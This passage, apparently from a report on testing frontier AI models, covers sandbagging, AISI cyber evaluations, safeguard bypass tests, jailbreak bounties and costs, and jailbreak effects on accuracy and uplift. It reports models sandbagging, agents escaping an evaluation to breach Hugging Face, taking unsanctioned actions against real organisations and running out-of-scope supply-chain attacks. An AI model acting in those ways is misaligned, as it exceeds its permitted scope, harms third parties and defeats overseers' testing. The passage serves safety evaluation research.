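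If OpenAI finds sandbagging, its 2025 framework lets testers either find a way of eliciting the model that overcomes it or use a conservative upper bound based on results where the model was not holding back. For example, if a model scores 30% on a test that it seems to recognise, and between 60% and 75% on similar tasks where testers see no sign of sandbagging, they would use 75%. This depends on spotting the sandbagging, and a model that held back evenly on every task would leave testers with no higher score to use.

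### Containing the test

Switching safeguards off can also make the test more dangerous, since the same classifiers that stop a criminal might stop an agent that goes beyond its instructions. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with its cyber classifiers disabled, took the other two. Neither model was on sale in the configuration AISI tested, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.

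The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an internal cyber evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had not been monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Every developer has to decide how tightly to contain a model before the test has shown how capable the model is.

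Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how AISI then looked for this kind of behaviour in a simulation with no live systems. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people's programs rely on) in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. These attacks were outside the scope of the task AISI had set. Astra often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval.

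These figures measure how often a model did something harmful that nobody had asked for, not how much it would help a criminal. They do show that Astra could finish such an attack in simulation. A model that never attempted one might have had the same skill, so the 6.3% and the zero are weak evidence of what the older models could do. AISI's main reservation was that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

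### Recording what stayed on: the Zero Energy test

AISI's most difficult cyber test so far, Zero Energy, shows how much the meaning of a result depends on the test's conditions. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike earlier tests, it has no planted route for an attacker to find. The models' only objective was to take administrative control of the research part of the network, and they received no instructions on how to do it.

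AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but the results AISI published in December 2026 were very different.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
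| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate, even from so few runs. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate had been below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. GPT-6 Astra began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short.

Most of the conditions AISI reported made the task easier than a real attack, and a few made it harder. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of these conditions, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds that the models had no internet access.

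| Condition | How it affects the result |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards disabled | Shows what the model can do, and not what a member of the public would get |
| A setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended | Made the task easier |
| Automated protection ran on the computers, but no security team responded | Easier than attacking a well-staffed company |
| Some Windows protections were off, and software updates predated September 2026 | Probably made the task easier |
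| No internet access | May have made it harder, because the models could not look anything up |
| No human steering the model, and a limited budget | Probably made it harder |

AISI presented the results as the models' minimum capabilities and thought their real abilities were probably greater. That is reasonable with regard to budget and human help. But the setup error gave the models a starting position that a real attacker would first have to reach, so the results are not a minimum for an attack that begins outside the network. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

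In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautions against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He adds that they are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

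AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. The reply is about how hard it is for a customer to get the model's cyber ability out of the public version, which Zero Energy did not test. It doesn't dispute that the model has that ability.

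### What companies' rules require

OpenAI's rules on test configuration have changed considerably since the 2023 beta. Under that version, the company planned to run the same tests on a model with and without safeguards, and to rate the risk in each case as low, medium, high or critical. The rating without safeguards would guide how heavily OpenAI protected the model from theft. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower. In OpenAI's hypothetical example, a model with enough scaffolding could buy extra server space but failed once safeguards were in place, which helped lower its autonomy rating from medium to low.

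Repeating a capability test on a model that refuses shows little about what a persistent attacker would get. The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for testing the worst known case both before and after safeguards, but it relied on the same tests for both. In the 2025 version, OpenAI called re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and committed to assessing each safeguard separately.

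OpenAI now produces two documents for a capable model. A Capabilities Report covers whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, and a Safeguards Report covers how well the protections work. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal advisory group reviews both, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. OpenAI therefore assumes that safeguards are absent when it measures capability and takes them into account when it decides whether to release the model.

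Under the 2025 rules, testers use the model's most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time to estimate the most that the assumed attacker could get from the model. They adjust this to the access attackers will have, for example by training the model further if OpenAI plans to release the weights. They start with automated tests, for which the scores that indicate danger are set in advance. If the results are unclear, the advisory group can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials or work by outside experts. OpenAI promises independent capability testing only when it judges that a release needs deeper examination and a suitable tester is available.

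OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It too treats a one-time result as a lower bound. OpenAI says it has treated models as past a danger threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. This is a sensible way to handle a lower bound, since otherwise an unconvincing failure to elicit a dangerous capability would count as evidence that the model lacks it.

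In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after the Hugging Face breach and a finding that Astra might have reached the framework's critical level for cyber capability. The Next Web reported that outside organisations would take part in the revision. The most concrete change announced at the time was that classifiers would check every token the most capable models produced during training and internal use. This would take about 20% more computing power, and the aim was to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

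Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, testers should remove any safety mechanism that could hide a model's abilities, which leads to much the same test as OpenAI's. Other companies have published less about how they test. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, FAR.AI researchers wrote that they believed Meta had run its weapons-related tests of Llama models without trying to remove the safeguards.

The figures xAI published for Grok 4, described earlier, were rates at which the model answered harmful requests, so they are evidence about its safeguards but only weak evidence about what it knows.

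## Measuring how hard the safeguards are to bypass

After testing the model with its safeguards off, evaluators run a safeguard test to estimate how much time, money and skill an attacker needs to get past the protections on the public model. They give skilled people a set of harmful requests, pay them to get useful answers from the model, and record the hours or dollars it takes.

### Setting up a safeguard test

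AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out five steps for developers. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against which attackers, and describes the safeguards it plans to use. It then collects evidence that they work, plans to retest them at regular intervals, and decides whether the evidence and the plan together are good enough. AISI wants outside organisations to gather or check some of this evidence. Its full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template for developers to fill in.

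The first step matters because a developer that makes a vague promise, such as "strong protection against misuse", can describe almost any result as a success. Suppose it promises instead that a novice with $30,000 will need more than 200 hours to get answers to most of the requests on a list. If a tester does it in 60 hours, the developer has to improve the safeguards or withdraw the promise.

Specialists in the threat write the test requests, which should represent what someone following a particular route to harm would ask. The most realistic requests are also the most dangerous to give to testers, so a developer may substitute milder ones. Anthropic has found that some requests are easier to jailbreak than others, so a poor choice of substitutes could make the safeguards look stronger or weaker than they are.

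The testers should have at least the resources of the attacker they represent. Clymer and colleagues include internet access, other AI models and a cash budget. They also have the developer drop contractors who do much worse than the rest, because bored testers make safeguards look stronger than they are.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests giving testers further advantages, such as telling them exactly how the safeguards work or loosening the filters, because a criminal might put in much more effort than they do. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses with few testers, but the time they take no longer shows how hard the public version is to bypass. If a tester beats the loosened filters in ten hours, the public version might take anywhere from ten hours to a thousand.

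In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, testers can word a request however they like, split it across several conversations, and pick out the useful parts of the replies. A grader then scores the result from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the helpful-only model's answer. Evaluators therefore need the helpful-only model for this test too, as a baseline for scoring partial answers. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the grader checked whether an answer covered a minimum number of topics from a list of those a good answer would include. It also checked for technical depth and concrete steps, and took into account incomplete answers that still made significant progress.

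The results also depend on how much testers learn from the grader. A novice who follows a wrong answer may lose days before discovering the mistake, so the most realistic design penalises testers heavily for each wrong submission. Clymer and colleagues choose an easier design for their main test, in which people can resubmit every five minutes without penalty and see their score each time. They also consider telling testers the right answers beforehand. Both measures make the tester's job easier than the attacker's, so the developer gets a lower, more conservative estimate of the hours required.

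For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent. Suppose there are 50 requests. One tester gets no answers for 30 hours and then 40 in the next five, while another gets one answer an hour for 40 hours. Both get 40 answers, but the first has probably found a universal jailbreak that other people could copy. The second has been bypassing the safeguards one request at a time, so anyone else who wanted the same answers would have to repeat much of the work.

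The AI Security Institute points out that testing every safeguard together is often impractical. For example, testers who keep losing their accounts to bans have less time to look for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues have a separate group measure how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and ask experts to estimate the effect of illegal methods that the group can't try. If a tester would have lost five accounts during 20 hours of work, and replacing each one takes 8 hours, the adjusted bypass time is 60 hours.

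### Why a refusal rate is not enough

A much easier test is to send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and count how many it refuses. AISI accepts this as one kind of evidence, and the test catches careless gaps, but it provides little evidence of what a determined attacker could get from the model.

A model that refuses harmful requests can still be easy to jailbreak, as FAR.AI's results for the *AI Security Leaderboard* show. The researchers sent each request to each model ten times without a jailbreak and counted the model as complying if any answer passed their checks. Every model refused almost all the chemistry and explosives requests. Yet the researchers estimated that an attacker with their software could find a universal jailbreak for chemistry on one of those models, Grok 4.5, for about $100.

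A refusal rate is an average over existing prompts, but an attacker can keep changing a prompt until it works. For its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, in a test of about 10,000 prompts. Its new classifiers blocked 99.7% of them, so about 30 got through. If every new prompt had an independent 0.3% chance of getting through, someone who tried 1,000 would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and 1,000 suspicious prompts from one account should attract attention. Still, people in Anthropic's bounty programme and its other tests found several jailbreaks.

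A low blocking rate can also be misleading. The same classifiers blocked 64.6% and 72.3% of the items in two public tests of hazardous knowledge, but 100% of the items from an internal study of attack planning. The public tests leave out the questions most directly related to such an attack, so Anthropic didn't expect its classifiers to block everything in them.

Fixed lists are more useful for comparing two versions of the same safeguards. Anthropic collected jailbreaks from an early bounty, choosing those that had produced answers at least half as detailed as the helpful-only model's. Its previous classifiers blocked 93.1% of these jailbreaks, and its new ones blocked 98.3%. That is a real improvement against known attacks, but it doesn't show how well the classifiers would block new ones.

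### Hundreds of people against Anthropic's classifiers

In its first large test of the classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version. They spent more than 3,000 hours on it by Anthropic's estimate, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. To count as universal, a method had to produce answers to most of the questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

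Anthropic later ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and they averaged 50. On the sixth question, testers needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. A method that had worked on seven questions didn't carry over easily to the last one, which took everyone at least three more hours.

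The 50-hour average for finding a universal jailbreak covers only the people who succeeded. The hours of everyone who gave up are also part of the effort required. If the 339 people had spent ten hours each, the total would be 3,390 hours, or about 850 for each of the four successes. On that assumption, someone who doesn't know whether they have the skill should expect to need closer to 850 hours, while a group that can hire one of the four people who succeeded should expect closer to 50.

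The testers also had a grader to tell them which answers were good enough. A criminal would have to judge this alone, and a novice might be unable to, so the same search would probably take longer outside the test.

Anthropic gave several reasons not to apply these results directly to its products. The classifiers it deployed were smaller than the ones in the tests and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, either of which might make them weaker. The questions attackers need answered might be easier to jailbreak than those in the tests. Few AI companies used such classifiers at the time, so attackers had little experience with them and would probably improve, though defenders would improve as well.

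Anthropic also pays for jailbreaks through its bounty programme. In May 2025 the rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, with more for methods that worked on more questions and gave better answers. Anthropic calculated that the top reward came to $520 an hour for a skilled tester who needed 50 hours, but that rate assumes the tester succeeds. At the success rate of the 339 people in the public challenge, about 1.2%, the top reward would be worth about $307 on average, or $31 an hour for ten hours' work. The programme may therefore attract fewer skilled people than one would expect from the $520 rate.

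By then, the bounty and other tests had found what Anthropic called a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, most of which gave much poorer answers than an unprotected model. The company planned to monitor black-market prices for jailbreaks and consider raising its rewards if those prices were higher. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' example has up to $30,000, enough to outbid Anthropic's top reward. But selling a jailbreak would be much riskier than collecting a bounty, and Anthropic thought such a sale unlikely.

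*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the next generation of classifiers by people recruited with the help of HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system. The researchers again set eight questions, but classed a jailbreak as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five that each scored at least half as much as the unprotected model's. This is a better definition for judging risk than requiring all eight, because six good answers may be enough for an attacker. The testers reported their own development times, so these times are approximate.

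### How long AISI's experts took

AISI's specialists attack systems from several companies, which makes the results easier to compare. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The time needed to bypass safeguards rose sharply for some systems. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert bypassed the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes because it still had a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expected a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack.

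The comparison has only one time for each model. Finding a jailbreak depends partly on luck, so another expert might have needed three hours for the second model, or twenty. The increase from minutes to hours is too large to be explained by luck alone, but the exact multiple of 40 is unreliable. AISI warns that it measured whether the models complied, not whether the information was accurate or a novice could use it.

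AISI's seven hours and the 33 or more hours in Anthropic's public challenge don't show that one company's safeguards were stronger, because the systems, subject matter and testers were all different. An estimate in hours is only meaningful with a description of who spent them.

The time needed to jailbreak a model also varies by subject and by company. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies described a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. He also reported that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Thorough testing of a company's biology safeguards therefore doesn't show that its cyber safeguards are strong.

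The safeguards on newer or more capable models aren't necessarily harder to bypass. Across the models in a public attack competition, AISI found that scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

### The price of an automated search

For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI measured the cost of bypassing safeguards in dollars. Its researchers tested public versions of models from four companies in June and July 2026. Software generated 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and an experienced tester designed 500 more. The researchers tried them on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

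They tried each combination on 8 requests in a domain, and on 24 more only if it worked on at least half. If it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72 requests for that domain. A combination that worked on at least 54 of the 72 (75%) counted as a universal jailbreak.

The researchers used three automatic graders, which checked whether an answer complied, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. The graders' verdicts matched human judgements on 89% of 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed jailbreak attempts as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so their errors tended to make safeguards look stronger than they were.

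The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, success rates of about 6% and 2%. The expert's set of combinations was half the size but produced 385 and 231, or about 77% and 46%. Random search therefore greatly overstates the effort required of someone who knows which techniques tend to work. Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

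FAR.AI then estimated what it would cost an attacker to find one universal jailbreak by random search. It assumed the attacker would try each combination on 8 requests, test the promising ones on about 100, and stop at the first that passed the longer test.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
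| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

These costs are mainly fees for using the models. They exclude the work of building FAR.AI's software, so they understate the cost to an attacker starting from scratch. The researchers consider them better for ranking models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. If the attacker skips the quick check and tests every combination in full, the median cost across the five domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini, but the models' ranking stays the same.

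The $14,200 figure means that the search found no successes. Dividing the cost of the search by zero would give an infinite cost per success, so the researchers divide by three instead. A search that produces three successes on average has about a 5% chance of producing none, so three is the highest average they can't rule out at 95% confidence. An attacker using the same method should have to spend at least $14,200 per success, and possibly far more.

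The limit comes from the size of the test, which is why the same figure appears in 12 of the 20 results. Grok 4.5 gets it for biology, even though its other safeguards were bypassed for $102 to $206, and Claude Fable 5 gets it for every safeguard tested. The test can't show whether their biology safeguards are equally strong or very different. A search ten times as large that still found nothing would raise the limit to about $142,000 without any change to the models.

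Even the $14,200 limit is less than half the $30,000 budget of Clymer and colleagues' novice. Finding nothing at that limit therefore doesn't rule out a successful attack by someone with $30,000, although a novice would be unlikely to have FAR.AI's software. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which they consider especially effective against the strongest safeguards but much more expensive to run.

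Updates can weaken some safeguards while strengthening others. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5, while the random search found more on the newer model overall. The leaderboard tests came before GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026. OpenAI's own jailbreak tests of Astra, which left out the production safeguards, aren't comparable with FAR.AI's.

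### What it means to find nothing

In Anthropic's first large test, participants spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. This may be weaker evidence than it sounds, because the public could spend many times as long searching for one.

Suppose each hour of attack has the same small, independent chance, λ, of producing a universal jailbreak. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then approximately e^(−λ*T*). If λ is 1 in 1,000 and *T* is 3,000, this is e^(−3), or about 5%. So at 95% confidence, 3,000 hours without a success rules out only rates above about one per 1,000 hours. At one per 1,000 hours, 100,000 hours of public attempts would produce about 100 universal jailbreaks.

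That is the worst case that fits the evidence, and the true rate could be much lower.

| True rate of discovery | Chance that 3,000 test hours find none | Average number found in 100,000 public hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 5% | 100 |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 74% | 10 |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 97% | 1 |
| 1 per 1,000,000 hours | 99.7% | 0.1 |

The test would probably have found nothing at any of the three lower rates, so it does little to distinguish between them. But ten universal jailbreaks after release would be much worse than a one in ten chance of a single one. To show with 95% confidence that 100,000 public hours would produce no more than one universal jailbreak on average, a developer would need about 300,000 test hours without finding one. At $100 an hour, that would cost $30 million.

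AISI's experts had broken every system they had tested, so a developer whose testers find nothing should usually assume that a universal jailbreak exists and that the testers haven't yet put in enough effort to find it.

The calculation wrongly treats all hours as alike. The 405 people in Anthropic's first test spent an average of about seven hours each, while everyone who answered all eight questions in the later challenge needed at least 33. If one person usually needs more than 30 hours to find a universal jailbreak, 405 people who each stop after seven will probably find nothing. Sixty people working 50 hours each would also total 3,000 hours, but they might find several. Some of the 405 may have worked much longer than average, and the two tests used different classifiers. Still, the first test is probably weaker evidence about persistent attackers than its total hours suggest.

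The same problem affects the estimate for the public. If the 100,000 hours come from 20,000 people who each give up after five hours, those people may produce far fewer than 100 jailbreaks. Evaluators should therefore report how long each tester worked as well as the total hours.

Skill also varies widely among testers. If a developer picked ten people at random from the 339 in the public challenge, it would have an 89% chance of missing all four who succeeded. Developers hire testers for their skill, which improves the odds, but a small team may still lack anyone who would have found the weakness.

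Hours of testing are not independent of each other. Testers tend to start with the same public techniques, so their second thousand hours may largely repeat the first. Successes are related too. Once somebody finds a method, others can produce variations on it, so a hundred public jailbreaks might represent only ten different ideas. FAR.AI adjusts its cost estimates for this by giving less weight to jailbreaks that share most of their techniques.

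The rate also changes as developers update their classifiers and attackers learn from one another, so AISI asks developers to repeat their tests.

Finally, testers who find no universal jailbreak may still have found one that is enough for an attacker who needs only one answer. In Anthropic's public challenge, 339 people got past the first question and four got past all eight. The first figure is the relevant one for that attacker.

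## What a successful bypass gives the attacker

An attacker who gets past the safeguards may not get a model as useful as the helpful-only version. The jailbroken model may give worse answers, or help with some steps of a project and refuse the rest. Getting its best answers may also require knowing how to ask and being able to recognise a mistake. Evaluators who take safeguards into account therefore need to know how close a jailbroken model comes to its score with safeguards off.

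### How much ability a jailbroken model loses

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and a formula:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ accuracy without safeguards

If a model gets 80% of questions right without safeguards and 60% when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax, or the share of accuracy lost, is 20/80, or 25%. The calculation includes only the questions that the jailbroken model answers, so refusals don't affect it.

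The tax is hard to measure on harmful requests, because judging a weapon design takes an expert and outsiders rarely have the unprotected model for comparison. The researchers instead trained or instructed Llama models to refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions with known answers, then jailbroke the models and graded their answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, so that the model would refuse them without added training or instructions. For comparison, they reworded the same problems to be about unicorns and magic potions.

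"The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight jailbreaks. Some barely reduced the model's accuracy, while the worst cut it by as much as 92% in mathematics. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest drop was 26%. Jailbreaks that got answers equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so the number of successful bypasses is a poor guide to how useful the answers are. Larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones.

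Newer models show a different pattern. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, where the authors work. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. The researchers used five multiple-choice tests, mostly of biology, tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. These are the results for the weakest model and for the strongest at its highest reasoning setting:

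| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Knowledge related to biological weapons | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology problem-solving | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Planning DNA cloning | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

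When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. Most of Opus's loss came from the cloning test, and it lost about 3.5% on average on the other four tests. The weaker models often failed to work out what a complicated jailbreak was asking, so they never got to the underlying question. This may also explain why the two studies disagree about larger models. Some of the jailbreaks that reduced accuracy most in the 2025 study rewrote the request, and a more capable model can't recover information that the rewriting removed.

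The percentages can overstate how much a jailbreak handicaps a model. Zhu and colleagues found that a jailbroken model tended to score about as well as an unjailbroken one that was one or two steps less capable. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 at its highest setting beat unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. If Sonnet 4.5's ability would already worry an evaluator, the performance that Opus 4.6 loses when jailbroken should not reassure them.

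The average also includes many jailbreaks that don't work against current classifiers. When the researchers tried them on three protected models with 25 harmful biology requests, most were blocked nearly every time. Some of the complicated ones got between 52% and 92% of requests through, but reduced the model's ability by about a third. The strongest, produced by an automated search, got 92–100% through and reduced ability by less than 5%. An attacker would choose that one, so the loss it causes matters more than the average.

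Jailbreaks may reduce a model's ability more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology research tasks to a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, compared with 8–15% for Opus 4.6 on the multiple-choice tests, and even with the strongest one it scored much lower than without a jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues had adapted these jailbreaks from ones meant for single questions, and a skilled attacker might adapt them better. But the researchers' attempts to hide the agent's work from monitoring left between a quarter and three quarters of it readable, and hiding everything might have reduced its ability further.

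The researchers advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe, unless they have measured it for the particular model, jailbreak and task. They studied only one company's models and used harmless questions in place of harmful ones, but their advice fits AISI's finding that jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as unprotected ones. Opus 4.6 is no longer Anthropic's strongest model, and the researchers expect later models to keep more of their ability when jailbroken.

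### From lost accuracy to lost uplift

A small loss of accuracy can remove most of the uplift. Suppose novices' plans score 50 out of 100 with only the internet and 70 with a helpful-only model, an uplift of 20 points. If a jailbreak lowers the model-assisted score by a quarter, the plans score 52.5, and seven eighths of the uplift is gone. If a stronger model raises the score to 90 and a jailbreak lowers it by 8%, the plans score about 83, and novices keep about 33 of the 40 points of uplift.

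In a small trial described in an appendix to its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic measured how much uplift remained after a jailbreak. The 24 participants had backgrounds in science or engineering but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours, spread over two or three days, to write a detailed plan for obtaining an infectious virus, and biosecurity specialists graded the plans. Eight participants had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a jailbreak an expert had recently developed.

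The trial detected no advantage for the group with the jailbreak over the internet group. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak had made the model much less helpful, but warned against assuming the same of other jailbreaks.

With eight people in each group, the trial was likely to detect only differences of around one and a half standard deviations or more, so the jailbreak could have given some uplift that it missed. The evidence that the jailbreak gave less uplift than the unprotected model is firmer, although technical problems may have contributed to the difference. Participants had trouble reaching the models and the jailbreak tool at first, so Anthropic gave them a third day.

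Anthropic's public challenge on chemical weapons also provided evidence that jailbreaks degrade answers. Across the eight questions, answers from successful jailbreaks contained an average of 4.8 of the details the grader looked for, compared with 7.0 for the helpful-only model. But testers could move on as soon as they reached the passing score, so they had little reason to look for a fuller answer. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the helpful-only ones. Anthropic acknowledged that the rules of the challenge probably caused much of the gap.

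A year later, Zhu and colleagues' results made it harder to treat the trial as typical. The results don't contradict the trial, since writing a plan over several days is more like Zhu and colleagues' agent tasks than a multiple-choice test. But the trial used one jailbreak on a 2025 model, so it is weak evidence about what a jailbreak of a 2026 model would give an attacker.

### What novices get from models in practice

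Uplift also depends on what a person can do with the answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to several companies' models with their safeguards on. The study came from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered written questions, alternating between using the models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, used either the models or only the internet for longer computing tasks, with time limits of up to 13 hours.

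Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Their odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts using only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

The safeguards seem to have hindered few participants. The researchers found no sign of difficulty with them in the responses of 89.6% of those who used the models, and concluded that current protections "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the figure comes mainly from AI systems classifying what participants wrote. It would include anyone who had trouble but didn't mention it, and the study wasn't designed to measure how many requests the models blocked.

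The tests also involved less dangerous material than a real attack would. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, leaves out some clearly hazardous information, so participants may rarely have needed a bypass. Anthropic's classifiers still blocked most of its items, but only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released with those classifiers. The study is good evidence that most mid-2025 safeguards left a great deal of sensitive biology available to novices, but poor evidence about how well safeguards stop someone who asks directly for help with a weapon.

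Participants also failed to make full use of the models. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49% and novices using them scored 25%. When novices with models were completely confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. The models did worse than the novices on one broad academic exam, so human involvement isn't always a drawback. But an attacker who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may be unable to use much of a model's ability, even if the jailbreak takes no effort.

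*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-participant trial that Musheno cites. The research group Active Site ran the trial with the models' safety classifiers switched off, so it did not test safeguards. Participants spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

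People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis of all the tasks together, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with models, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials. The researchers compared heavier and lighter users on one task, growing cells, and the heavier users did no better.

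For novices doing hands-on work, a written test score measured with safeguards off probably overstated how much a perfect bypass of a mid-2025 model would have helped them. This is a reason to lower the risk estimate, but it is unrelated to safeguards and may weaken as models improve and people learn to use them. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

The two larger studies don't show how much uplift safeguards remove, because neither compared protected and unprotected versions of the same models. Anthropic's trial did, but it had only 24 participants.

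### Whether an attacker needs a universal jailbreak

Much safeguard testing concentrates on universal jailbreaks. Anthropic gave two reasons for this in 2025. It assumed that an attacker needs sustained help, and so needs a method that works repeatedly and gives good answers. It also said that when it first set its standard, anyone could easily find universal jailbreaks for most models, so making them scarce was the clearest way to reduce the risk.

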